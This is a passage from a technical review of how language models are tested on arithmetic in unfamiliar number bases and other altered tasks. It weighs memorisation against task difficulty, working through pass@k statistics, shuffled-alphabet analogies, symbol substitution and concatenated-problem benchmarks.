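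GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved all 30 puzzles. GPT-4 missed only two, the versions with letters in bases 12 and 16. GPT-3.5 solved 14 of the 30. It failed both versions in base 8 and solved both in bases 7, 9, 11 and 18, so there is no sign that common bases were easier. When Bhattacharya and colleagues gave models harder puzzles based on real languages, the models struggled mainly because the puzzles left operations such as addition unstated, as English does in "twenty-three".

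These results don't show that GPT-4o could add in base 9. The task is to work out how symbols map to quantities, but the template has a shortcut. Replacing B with C changes the total by the same amount whether the first symbol is A or D, so D C = D B + A C − A B. In base 7, with A = 5, B = 1, C = 6 and D = 4, the three clues are 36, 41 and 29 in decimal, so the answer is 29 + 41 − 36 = 34. If the puzzles in other bases follow the same template, a model can solve them all with decimal arithmetic, without identifying the base.

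### Base 2 in a study of memorisation

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for signs of memorisation in a model's step-by-step working. They used OLMo 2 13B, an open model whose training text researchers can search. In one altered condition they rewrote the numbers in GSM8K problems in base 2, and in two others they used larger numbers and decimal fractions. Accuracy fell from 82.0% on the original problems to 25.6% on the altered ones. On bare formulas taken from the solutions, it fell from 89.8% to 39.3%.

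Those drops in accuracy combine all three alterations. Each alteration supplied a third of the altered problems, so OLMo's accuracy on the base-2 word problems could have been anywhere from 0% to about 77%. Base 2 is also common in computing, but grade-school word problems with every quantity written in binary are rare. How common a base is overall may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model has seen a particular task in that base.

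To look for memorisation, Li and colleagues took the 20 most likely candidates for each token in the model's working. They checked whether the model gave higher probabilities to those that appeared more often in the training text alongside parts of the current context. A strong match suggests that familiar combinations of words and numbers influenced the model's choice of token. In one base-2 problem, the model correctly halved 100101100 to get 10010110 but then converted the result to 180 instead of 150. The number 180 had often appeared in the training text near strings from the question.

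Correct steps matched the training frequencies more closely than incorrect ones on the original problems, but less closely on the altered problems. Li and colleagues infer that the model relied on familiar patterns that no longer applied. The measure also helped somewhat in locating errors. Within faulty steps in the word problems, the highest-scoring token was wrong 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a randomly chosen token. All of this evidence is correlational, and it pools base 2 with the other alterations.

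They also argue that writing out the working makes the model depend more on memorisation, because it widened the gap on bare formulas. Accuracy fell by 22 points without working, from 33.3% to 11.3%, and by about 50 points with it. But the model started from a much higher accuracy with working and kept 44% of it, compared with 34% without. The wider gap is therefore weak evidence that working makes the model depend more on memorisation.

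### What is known about newer models

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective*, still listed non-decimal arithmetic as a critical limitation of the models they tested. Their benchmark measures how much accuracy a model loses when the symbols change but the rule stays the same, for instance when a binary sum uses A and B instead of 0 and 1. Combining this test with a change of base could show how much of the accuracy gap in bases 11 and 16 comes from using letters as digits.

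*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models on the 2023 arithmetic data and reports scores of 82.7 for GPT-5, 65.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 52.4 for Llama 4 Scout. These scores are not comparable with GPT-4's 38.6% in base 9, because Yang and colleagues first gave the models a correct analysis of which variables affected which, and they scored the answers with F1, a measure that combines missed and incorrect items. They don't report separate results for each base or a base-10 score, so readers can't calculate the default-altered gap. The newer models may also have seen the sums in training, since Wu and colleagues released their data, prompts and model responses.

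It is unclear whether the 2023 results hold for current models. Those results include GPT-4's 60-point gap on two-digit sums in base 9, the 11.5-point gap that remained with 16 examples, and the failures of Claude and PaLM-2 on the comprehension check. A search of preprints found no test of the leading 2026 models in non-decimal bases, although results may exist elsewhere.

The closest thing to a current test is the October 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, who compared bases 7 and 10 on eight open-weight reasoning models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. Each model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once in 32 attempts. On average, the models never solved 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems. These two results differ in operation as well as base, so the difference between them is not a default-altered gap. Measuring that gap would require comparing multiplication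 in both bases, with the same number of digits and the same number of attempts.

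## Sampling repeatedly before calling a problem unsolved

A model that gets a problem wrong once may get it right on the next try. Suppose a model scores 10% on a base-7 test with one attempt per problem. It might have a 10% chance of solving each problem, in which case it can do base-7 arithmetic but usually makes a mistake. Its pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, would then be about 97%. Or it might always solve the same tenth of the problems and never solve the rest, in which case its pass@32 would still be 10%. The model may then be unable to do base-7 arithmetic at all, and its correct answers may be coincidental matches.

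### Why mean accuracy is not enough

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Its chance of solving the problem at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.1 and k = 32, that is 1 − 0.9³², or 96.6%. Pass@k for a whole benchmark is the average of this quantity over the problems. The next table shows this average for three imaginary models, each with a mean accuracy of 10%.

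| Chance of success per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every problem | 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 20% on half the problems, 0% on the rest | 10% | 42% | 50% |
| 100% on a tenth of the problems, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Putting the mean accuracy into the formula would give 97% for all three models, which is right only for the first. Extra attempts help a lot on problems with a small chance of success, a little on easy ones, and not at all on impossible ones. So for a given mean, Pass@k is highest when all problems are equally hard, and using the mean can overestimate it but never underestimate it. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) avoid this error in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* by computing Pass@k for each task and then averaging.

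The spread of difficulty also determines how the score grows with more attempts. For any one solvable problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average of this chance across the benchmark can shrink much more slowly, as a power of k, if enough problems have success rates close to zero.

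In practice the tester doesn't know p, only that c of n attempts were correct. Substituting c/n for p is slightly biased. The usual estimate instead considers every possible set of k attempts from the n and finds the share that contain at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 4 correct answers in 32 attempts, this gives a Pass@8 of 70.5%, while substitution gives 65.6%. For k = 1 the estimate is just c/n, so a tester who has made 32 attempts should use all of them for Pass@1 too.

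Repeated attempts can't replace testing on more problems, though. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The standard error was 2.5 percentage points when they treated the 400 outcomes as separate tasks, but 7.3 when they accounted for the attempts being grouped by task.

### Bases 7 and 10 with 32 attempts

Liu and colleagues compared bases 7 and 10 in a paper mainly about when a model can reliably reuse intermediate results instead of starting again. The paper also covers paired mathematics problems. The eight models tested on arithmetic were four sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill (R1 for short) from 1.5B to 14B, two Qwen3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. Each model added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in both bases, attempting every problem 32 times. With 50 problems for each of the 320 combinations of model, base, operation and digit count, this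 produced 512,000 responses.

In 235 of the 320 conditions, including all 80 for base-10 addition, the model solved every problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, 40% of problems stayed unsolved when averaged over its 80 conditions, and more than half stayed unsolved in 33 of them.

That 40% should be compared with the unsolved share for base-10 multiplication. Liu and colleagues plot the base-10 results for each model and digit count but don't give a numerical average. They do state that base-7 multiplication had the largest average unsolved share of the four combinations, so the base-10 share was lower than 40%. The gap in Pass@32 between base-10 and base-7 multiplication was therefore above zero and no more than about 40 points.

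The other counts narrow this down only a little. Unsolved problems remained in 85 conditions, at least 33 of them base-7 multiplication, so at most 52 of the 160 conditions for base-10 multiplication and base-7 addition had any. Multiplying long base-10 numbers is hard for many models, so there is no reason to assume that the base-10 figure is near zero. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), smaller models collapsed at four-digit multiplication and every model failed at 15 digits.

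Liu and colleagues report figures for several individual conditions in base 7. The last column below shows what Pass@32 would be if every problem had the success rate in the Pass@1 column.

| Model and base-7 task | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Pass@32 if all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B, three-digit addition | 8% | 98% | 93% |
| R1-14B, six-digit multiplication | 14% | 84% | 99% |
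| R1-7B, four-digit multiplication | 0% | 26% | 0% |
| R1-1.5B, multiplication with seven or more digits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On three-digit addition, R1-1.5B looks like the first imaginary model, with a modest chance of getting almost any given problem right. About 14% of these sums are coincidental matches, so a model that always added in decimal would stay near 14% no matter how many times it tried. Random guessing wouldn't reach 98% either, because three-digit base-7 sums have 587 possible values and 32 guesses would include the right one only about 5% of the time. R1-1.5B must therefore be able to add in base 7, though not reliably.

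A model is more likely to guess the right answer when the sums are shorter. The one-digit sums in this experiment have only 11 possible values, so 32 random guesses would include the right one about 95% of the time. Pass@32 is therefore a poor measure of ability on these sums, and a tester should look at Pass@1 instead.

R1-14B's products varied more in difficulty. If it had a 14% chance of solving each of the 50 on every attempt, we would expect fewer than one to remain unsolved after 32 attempts, but eight did. Part of the mismatch could be noise, since Liu and colleagues calculate Pass@1 from the first attempt alone, and 14% means seven correct answers. Using only the first attempt also explains how R1-7B could score 0% on Pass@1 and still solve 26% of the problems later, and how R1-1.5B's 98% could exceed the 93% in the last column.

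Going from 16 to 32 attempts per problem reduced the unsolved share by only 3.1 percentage points on average, but by 32 points in one condition. A tester with limited resources could start with 16 attempts and make more where the score is still rising.

### What 32 failures establish

A model that fails a problem 32 times could still have an appreciable chance of solving it. A common rule puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate at about 3/n after n attempts without a success, which is roughly 9% for 32 attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, apply the same rule to 128 attempts, for a limit of 2.3%. They also show how a model can fail a problem despite being able to do every part of it. If a task has five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it completes all five about 0.24% of the time and has roughly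 a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts.

Such rare successes occur on ordinary benchmarks. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, analysed public data with 10,000 attempts per problem. A Llama 3 model solved one GSM8K problem in only 13 of the 10,000 attempts, although it solved every other problem in the set more than a fifth of the time. With 32 attempts, it would have a 96% chance of failing every time, and the problem would be counted as unsolved.

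Singh and Singh also prove that results from n attempts per problem generally can't determine Pass@k for k greater than n, even with an unlimited number of problems, because quite different mixtures of hard and impossible problems can produce the same counts. For one model on MATH problems, the results of 16 attempts per problem were compatible with a wide range of shares still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, with the highest more than 2,600 times the lowest. Extrapolating from a curve fitted to the first 32 attempts is therefore only as reliable as the curve's assumed shape.

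Failure on a whole set of problems is stronger evidence than failure on one. R1-1.5B made 1,600 attempts at 50 seven-digit base-7 multiplication problems and got none right. By the same rule, its average success rate on them was probably below 0.2%. It also failed every attempt at eight, nine and ten digits. This is good evidence that the model almost never multiplies base-7 numbers this long correctly under the test conditions.

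Those conditions include a limit of 10,240 tokens per response, which may well have cut off some long multiplications. Responses averaged 7,391 tokens in base-7 multiplication, compared with 2,702 in base-10 addition. Liu and colleagues don't report how many responses reached the limit, and that average is compatible with any share up to 72%. When a base-7 response contains no boxed answer, their program takes the last string of digits as the answer, which is likely to be an intermediate result if the working is unfinished.

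More attempts don't help if the token limit is too low. A model that always needs 12,000 tokens to compute a product can't finish within 10,240, however well it multiplies. Singh and Singh treat the success rate as a property of the whole set-up, including the token limit and the scoring program, so changing either one changes the quantity being measured. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), four reasoning models hit a much higher limit, 32,768 tokens, on about 7–11% of AIME attempts but on less than 1% of MATH500 attempts. A tester should count the responses that reach the limit in each condition and rerun some of the unsolved problems with a higher limit.

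The 32 attempts may also be too similar to one another. Nguyen and colleagues found that training a model on worked solutions can raise Pass@1 while lowering Pass@k for large k, because the model starts problems in fewer ways. Making it vary its first tokens recovered some of the lost solutions without further training, so a reasoning model that misses a problem 32 times might solve it with a different opening. Temperature also affects how much the attempts vary, because a higher temperature makes the output more random. Liu and colleagues ran the GPT-OSS models at a temperature of 1.0 and the others at 0.6, so the benefit of retrying is not strictly comparable across the eight models.

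### If only multiplication suffers

Suppose a model adds as well in base 7 as in base 10 but multiplies much worse in base 7. Its addition scores would show that it can read base-7 numbers and carry at 7. Multiplication also requires single-digit products, such as 5 × 6 = 42 in base 7. The decimal equivalent, 5 × 6 = 30, is very common in training data. Lower scores on multiplication alone would therefore be consistent with a model that has a general method for carrying but relies on a memorised decimal times table.

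It would also fit a model that is slightly less accurate at every step in base 7. Column addition of two ten-digit numbers takes about 10 steps, while long multiplication takes 100 single-digit products, plus the additions that combine them. Suppose the model gets 99% of steps right in base 10 and 95% in base 7, and that errors are independent:

| Task | Pass@1, base 10 | Pass@1, base 7 | Pass@32, base 10 | Pass@32, base 7 |
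|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 10 steps | 90% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplication, 100 steps | 37% | 0.6% | 100% | 17% |

Pass@32 shows an 83-point penalty on multiplication but none on addition, although the loss per step is the same for both operations. The addition penalty is visible only in Pass@1, the first-attempt accuracy, so a tester should check that Pass@1 on addition is equal in the two bases before concluding that base 7 affects only multiplication.

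R1-7B's results suggest that this kind of compounding matters. In 32 attempts per problem, it left 6% of three-digit base-7 products unsolved and 74% of four-digit ones. Three-digit multiplication takes 9 single-digit products, and four-digit multiplication takes 16. If all problems of one length are equally hard, solving 94% of the three-digit ones implies a success rate of about 8.4% per attempt, or 76% per step over nine steps. Sixteen steps at 76% would succeed about 1.2% of the time, which predicts a Pass@32 of about 33%. The observed figure was 26%. This calculation ignores the additions and any differences between problems, but it shows that a sudden drop need not mean that the model has switched to a method that doesn't work.

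Wang and colleagues found a similar relationship in invented algebraic systems. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps predicted its accuracy on the whole task, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96.

Conversion could also produce a penalty on multiplication alone. A model that converts to decimal, multiplies there and converts back has to write the product in as many as 20 base-7 digits, with place values up to about 11 quadrillion, while a sum has at most 11 digits.

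Testing single-digit products would help separate these explanations. Of the 36 products of two non-zero base-7 digits, 22 are written differently in decimal. If a model gets most of those 22 wrong, and especially if it gives the decimal products, the times table is a likely cause. If it gets them all right but still fails on longer products, the cause is more likely the length of the working, conversion or the token limit.

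Liu and colleagues did not run such a check, and they draw no conclusion about memorisation from the arithmetic results. They note that familiarity can let a model skip steps, but also that comparing the bases "cannot determine the process used to obtain an answer". GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 116 to 153 tokens on one- and two-digit decimal products, which leaves little room for working. Such short responses are consistent with the model recalling the products, but a quick, general method could also produce them.

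## Checking whether the altered task is simply harder

A model can lose accuracy in base 7 without having memorised anything about base 10. The altered task may take more steps, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. It may also require an extra skill, such as converting numbers or remembering an invented rule, that has little to do with what the tester wants to measure. Researchers have debated this at length for a different kind of puzzle, with experiments supporting both sides.

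### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change and has to change another in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, beat the average score of 57 students on most types of these puzzles. They concluded that it could reason by analogy.

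Critics suspected that the ordinary alphabet was too familiar. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), shuffled the alphabet and also used steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 then did much worse than people on almost every type of puzzle. Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), tested this more systematically, using 28 alphabets with 2 to 20 letters moved and nine more made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets and GPT-4 averaged 45.2%. People did about as well with an altered alphabet as with the usual one, while the models got worse. Both people and models did badly on the hardest puzzles whatever the alphabet, so little can be learned from those results.

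Misunderstanding the alphabet doesn't explain GPT-4's scores. In a comprehension check, it named the next letter correctly every time, even for letters that had moved, and the previous letter at least 97% of the time.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) offered another explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to convert letters into positions, which takes counting, and that language models count badly. One shuffled alphabet began with x y l k w b f z t n and ended with p d i c s e. Given that b f z t becomes b f z n, the solver has to change p d i c in the same way. The first change turns positions 6 7 8 9 into 6 7 8 10, so 21 22 23 24 should become 21 22 23 25, which is p d i s.

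They then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It solved the puzzles about as well as people did, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. The version with code access used code without being told to, and only to find the letters' positions. Of its remaining errors, 46% followed a simpler but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

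The experiment supports the counting explanation less strongly than it seems to, because the two conditions differed in more than the use of code. In the condition without code, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to give only the answer. GPT-4 with code could write out its reasoning, and usually did. It also ran at a higher temperature, on 120 problems instead of 600, and the researchers asked again whenever it declined to answer. Writing out the reasoning might have produced much of the improvement by itself, and a run with written reasoning but no code would have shown how much.

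Lewis and Mitchell also reject the premise that a solver must know each letter's position. A solver can see that n follows t in the shuffled alphabet by looking at the list, without knowing that t is ninth. GPT-4's success at naming the next letter suggests that it could do this. They add that code helped less with puzzles that involved repairing or sorting a sequence. This would be surprising if counting were the only obstacle, since a program can easily sort letters once it has their positions.

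Their other experiment is harder to explain by counting. In a digit matrix, the solver fills in the blank in a three-by-three grid of digits that follows a pattern. The blank is normally at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it elsewhere in one version, and in another they replaced the digits with symbols:

| Solver | Usual puzzle | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
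| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Moving the blank lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points but didn't make the puzzle harder for people. GPT-4 could also locate the blank in all nine positions of a test grid. Perhaps a model can fill a blank at the end by continuing the text, which is mostly what it was trained to do. Replacing digits with symbols made little difference, though that version left out the patterns in which digits go up or down, because symbols have no order.

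### How far the reply carries over to number bases

A model may fail any altered task because of a side demand of the test rather than because it lacks the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues compare this to testing young children or animals, who may fail for the same reason. In base arithmetic, the side demands include reading letters as digits and, for a model that converts between bases, working out place values.

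Carrying at 7 is part of what a base-7 test is meant to measure, not an incidental demand. This also limits what a test with code can show. In a letter-string puzzle, a program can find the positions, but the model still has to see how the first string changed. In base arithmetic, the model would have almost nothing left to do, because a single Python instruction reads "66" as a base-7 number and the program would do the addition as well. A perfect score with code would show that the model had understood the base and that its earlier errors came from doing the addition, but not whether its own way of adding depends on decimal habits.

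Difficulty also can't easily explain why GPT-4 does much better in base 8 than in base 9, since the arithmetic is nearly the same in both. But difficulty could still explain much of the gap between either base and base 10.

### Whether people would cope

If people do an altered task as well as the usual one, it probably isn't much harder in itself. Wu and colleagues suggest that people might do worse in an unfamiliar base under a fixed time limit, but not necessarily if they had plenty of time to reason and revise. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they manage on a given occasion. On this view, someone who adds slowly and makes mistakes in base 9 still has a general method of adding.

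They did not test this suggestion. It also partly favours the models, because a model that fails on a short budget might likewise have the competence. Wu and colleagues admit that their set-up may not have given the models enough room to work, but reply that worked examples could count as extra room and that a sizeable gap remained even with 16.

The letter-string results fit the suggestion, since people coped with shuffled alphabets in a session of 20 to 30 minutes. But adding in base 9 is probably harder for people than consulting a list of letters, because they have practised decimal sums for years. A tester could check this fairly cheaply by giving a few dozen adults the same sums, with paper and no time limit. Even if people found the sums easy, they could be hard for a model for reasons unrelated to memorisation, such as how it splits numbers into tokens.

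### Mistakes in ordinary decimal arithmetic

The difficulty objection is stronger because models make mistakes even under the familiar rule. In *AI-rithmetic*, a study from Google, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 decimal sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

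Most errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds as if one number were shifted sideways by a few places. In a close carry error, it carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. Together they made up 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while misalignment was more common in the other two.

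Misalignment appears to depend on how digits are split into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes, and the model did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. This is another reason to match base-7 and base-10 sums by digit count, since twelve-digit numbers might line up better than ten-digit ones.

Errors on columns with a close carry seem to be independent. If a model gets each such column wrong with probability p, it should get a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and Bie and colleagues found that this fits the data fairly well.

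If models make the same kind of slip in base 7, matching the digit count does not make the two conditions equally hard. The borderline totals in base 7 are 6 and 7. In long random sums in base b, the share of borderline columns is about (2b − 1)/b², which is 19% in base 10 and 27% in base 7. Suppose a model gets a tenth of these columns wrong and makes no other errors. It would score about 82.5% on ten-digit sums in base 10 and 76.4% in base 7, a gap of 6 points, even though it adds the same way in both bases.

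Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code. Its remaining errors came from not using the code or from copying the result wrongly.

Models can fail at even simpler tasks that require exactness. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items, such as the letter a repeated with commas in between. They define a model's counting capacity as the longest list it counts exactly right more often than not. The median was 50 items and the maximum was 627. As the lists grew longer, accuracy stayed near 100% and then collapsed within a narrow range. In the first version of the study, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, the models had no access to tools, so they couldn't run the one-line program that would have counted the items perfectly.

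Notation also mattered. One leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs did. Across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, turning it on produced a median change in capacity of zero, although the median model generated 224 times as much text.

Counting identical items is a poor proxy for column addition, though. Dai and Fan argue that written notes don't help much with counting because nothing in the list shows where a note belongs. When a task had a running value that models could name and write down, three models handled loads up to several times their counting capacity. A carry is such a value because it belongs to a particular column. The counting results also have little bearing on the shuffled alphabet, which has only 26 letters, all different.

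Newer models look better in an informal check. *LLM Mental Math* (2025) has models multiply seven pairs of numbers, five times each, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. No model had solved the largest product in May 2025, but rounding had made the expected answer wrong at the time, so the improvement on that item is uncertain.

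These perfect scores don't contradict the Google study, because the models are newer and no number has more than nine digits. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training, since people type pairs such as 1,234 × 5,678 to try out a calculator. Random nine-digit numbers would have avoided this problem. Still, it seems likely that a leading model in 2026 rarely makes mistakes on short decimal problems. If such a model did badly on equally short problems in base 7, a general weakness in exact calculation would be a poor explanation.

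### Nine ways to change a rule

Changing a rule without adding much work also limits the role of difficulty. *MatheMagic* takes single calculation steps from GSM8K solutions, such as 15 + 4 = 19, and applies one of nine transformations. The table shows what each does to 123 + 10, which is normally 133.

| Transformation | New rule in the example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swap symbols | + means × | 1,230 |
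| Swap digits | 1 and 3 trade places in the question and the result | 153 |
| Reverse digits | Reverse each number, add, then reverse the result | 223 |
| Rotate digits | Move each number's last digit to the front, add, then do the same to the result | 331 |
| Add a constant | Add 5 to the result | 138 |
| Negate | Change the sign of the result | −133 |
| Modular arithmetic | Give the remainder after dividing by 11 | 1 |
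| Trigonometric substitution | Replace the first number with cos 60° | 10.5 |
| Change base | Write the result in base 8 | 205 |

The amount of extra work depends on the alteration. Negating a result takes almost no effort, so a model that can do the original sum should be able to do the altered one. Reversing digits takes three extra operations. Changing the base affects only the result, so the model can add in decimal and then convert once. The task therefore tests conversion rather than addition in another base.

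The program generates questions from a random seed, so a tester can produce a new set at any time. The study used five sets of 405 questions. With neither the rule nor any examples, GPT-5 could match the correct answers only by coincidence, and it scored 19.8%. Its score rose to 73.3% with 8 examples and 87.2% with 512. Given the rule in words but no examples, it scored 83.7%, and with both the rule and 512 examples it scored 96.4%.

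With a score of 96.4%, neither difficulty nor old habits can be causing many errors. The lower score with the rule alone may partly reflect ambiguities in the prompts that examples would resolve. A hint such as "The numeral system was changed to base 8" leaves unclear whether the numbers in the question have changed too. The general instructions also require "decimal numbers only", which could reasonably be read as ruling out an answer in base 8.

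The study also separates two kinds of wrong answer. A reversion error is the answer under ordinary arithmetic, and a novel error is wrong under both the old and the new rule. With more examples, Qwen2.5 72B generally made fewer reversion errors and more novel ones, so it seems to have moved from ignoring the new rule to applying it incorrectly. It did well at adding a constant and negating but struggled with changing the base, as we would expect if difficulty caused the errors. But it still often reverted to ordinary arithmetic when it had to swap or reverse digits, even after 512 examples. Each explanation therefore seems to account for some of the errors.

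Coincidental matches between the altered and ordinary answers distort some of these results. For example, swapping 1 and 2 in the table instead of 1 and 3 would give 133, which is also the ordinary answer. Rotation often leaves short numbers unchanged, so Qwen could do fairly well by ignoring it. Its accuracy fell when the prompt stated the rule.

One comparison holds difficulty constant by giving the same questions to two related models. With 64 examples and no stated rule, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7%, while the version with extra mathematical training scored 20.4%, barely above the rate expected by coincidence. The extra training may have strengthened ordinary arithmetic habits, or it may have made the model worse at learning from examples in a prompt.

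*MatheMagic* has no human scores. Its researchers say that testing people would be expensive and that it would be hard to set a fair time limit for someone who had to read hundreds of examples.

### New symbols and redefined operators

A tester can also keep decimal arithmetic as it is and change only how the digits look. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol, so that 7 might become Y. The numbers had up to 20 digits. Accuracy collapsed:

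| Model | Ordinary digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 6.0% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of following a rule. The columns and carries are the same in both conditions, but in the altered task the model also has to translate every symbol into a digit and translate the answer back. With two ten-digit numbers, that means about 31 translations. If each were right 92% of the time, all of them would be right only about 7.5% of the time, even if the model added perfectly. The low scores therefore don't show by themselves that the models can't add without familiar digits. Testing translation alone would show how much of the loss comes from that step.

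Reasoning models' scores fell less. When scored on adding the digits within columns, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 73.8% to 0.8%, while a reasoning model of the same size and family fell from 68.9% to 42.9%. Writing out long reasoning gives a model room to translate the symbols, so the smaller drop fits the view that the extra steps were part of the problem. Another language model graded the column work, so these scores are less certain than those for final answers.

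Yan and colleagues also swapped the two numbers in each sum, which adds no work. Some small models solved A + B but not B + A, or the reverse, in about 20% of 50,000 pairs. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, got only about 43% of sums right. If its errors fell at random, it would solve exactly one of the two sums in about half of all pairs. Such disagreement therefore shows that a model is unreliable, not that it has memorised one order.

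Redefining the operators changes the rule more directly. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) kept the wording and structure of GSM8K problems but gave +, −, × and ÷ new meanings in each problem, which the prompt stated. For example, a + b might mean a + b − 2. They trained small models to write the solution as a graph, a list of operations with the earlier values each one uses, and then to state an answer.

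When a program executed Qwen3-4B's graphs using the operators' new meanings, 44.3% of the results were correct. Only 0.2% of the answers the model itself stated were correct, while 42.0% matched the answers to the original GSM8K problems. If the new operators had merely been hard to apply, the wrong answers should have been scattered rather than concentrated on the original answers.

Senatorov and colleagues describe these as memorised answers. That may be right, but a model that set up the problem correctly and then calculated with ordinary operators would also give the original answer, and the 42.0% is very close to the 44.3% of problems it set up correctly. Either way, the model relied on something specific to the default condition. Difficulty may still have contributed. The model had to state its answer without writing out the intermediate values, and it is hard to apply unfamiliar operators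 several times in a row that way, so a model might fall back on ordinary arithmetic.

### Separating difficulty from familiarity

No single control rules out the difficulty objection, but three steps together can show how much of a gap it explains.

1. **Match the number of steps.** Besides matching digit counts, Liu and colleagues use the same random seeds in bases 7 and 10. A tester can go further by counting the carries and borderline columns in each base-7 sum and choosing a decimal sum with the same numbers of each. For multiplication, the single-digit products count as steps too.

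2. **Compare the types of error.** In base 7, 45 + 36 is 114. An answer of 81 is the decimal sum, while 104 results from forgetting a carry. On longer sums, it helps to sort the missed carries by column total. Columns that add up to 7, 8 or 9 carry in base 7 but not in decimal, and columns that add up to 10 or more carry in both. If a model misses carries mainly at 7, it is probably making the same borderline slips that models make at 10 in decimal. If it misses them about equally at 7, 8 and 9 but rarely at 10 or above, it is probably following the decimal rule.

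3. **Add a control of equal length in familiar notation.** For a model that converts, the control for 66 + 50 could ask it to work out 6 × 7 + 6 and 5 × 7 + 0, add the results, and write the total as a × 49 + b × 7 + c, with a, b and c all below 7. This is the same calculation, but every number is in decimal and the question never mentions a base. For a model that adds in columns, weeks and days provide a familiar carry at 7. Adding 4 weeks 5 days to 3 weeks 6 days gives 8 weeks 4 days, which uses the same carry as the right-hand column of 45 + 36. It covers only that one carry, because seven weeks don't make up a larger unit.

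The control separates the effect of the extra steps from the effect of the base. Suppose a model scores 98% on ordinary decimal sums, 90% on the longer decimal control and 60% in base 7. The extra steps account for about 8 of the 38 points lost, and the other 30 come from something about base 7 itself. The types of error can help show whether the cause is a habit of working in decimal.

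## Concatenating independent problems in one prompt

Concatenating problems leaves each one unchanged, whereas a new number base changes the arithmetic, so testers have to argue about whether it also made the task harder.

Leaving the problems unchanged also limits what the test can show, because a model can still use answers it has memorised. A model that had memorised all 500 answers to MATH500 but could do no mathematics could answer nine of the problems in one prompt without losing accuracy. A model that works out each answer has to fit nine solutions into one response, and might well lose some accuracy. A drop in accuracy therefore points to trouble with length, interference between problems, or dividing effort among them. It is not in itself evidence of memorisation, nor is a steady score evidence of a general method.

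### How REST builds and scores its prompts

The main experiment on hard mathematics comes from Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, short for Reasoning Evaluation through Simultaneous Testing. It turns an existing benchmark into a concatenated one in four steps:

1. Choose the number of questions per prompt, s, which they call the stress level.
2. Join s consecutive questions, label them Q1, Q2 and so on, and ask the model to answer them one by one.
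3. Move forward by one question and build the next prompt, going back to the start when the benchmark runs out.
4. Extract the answers from each response, mark every question separately, and average the marks.

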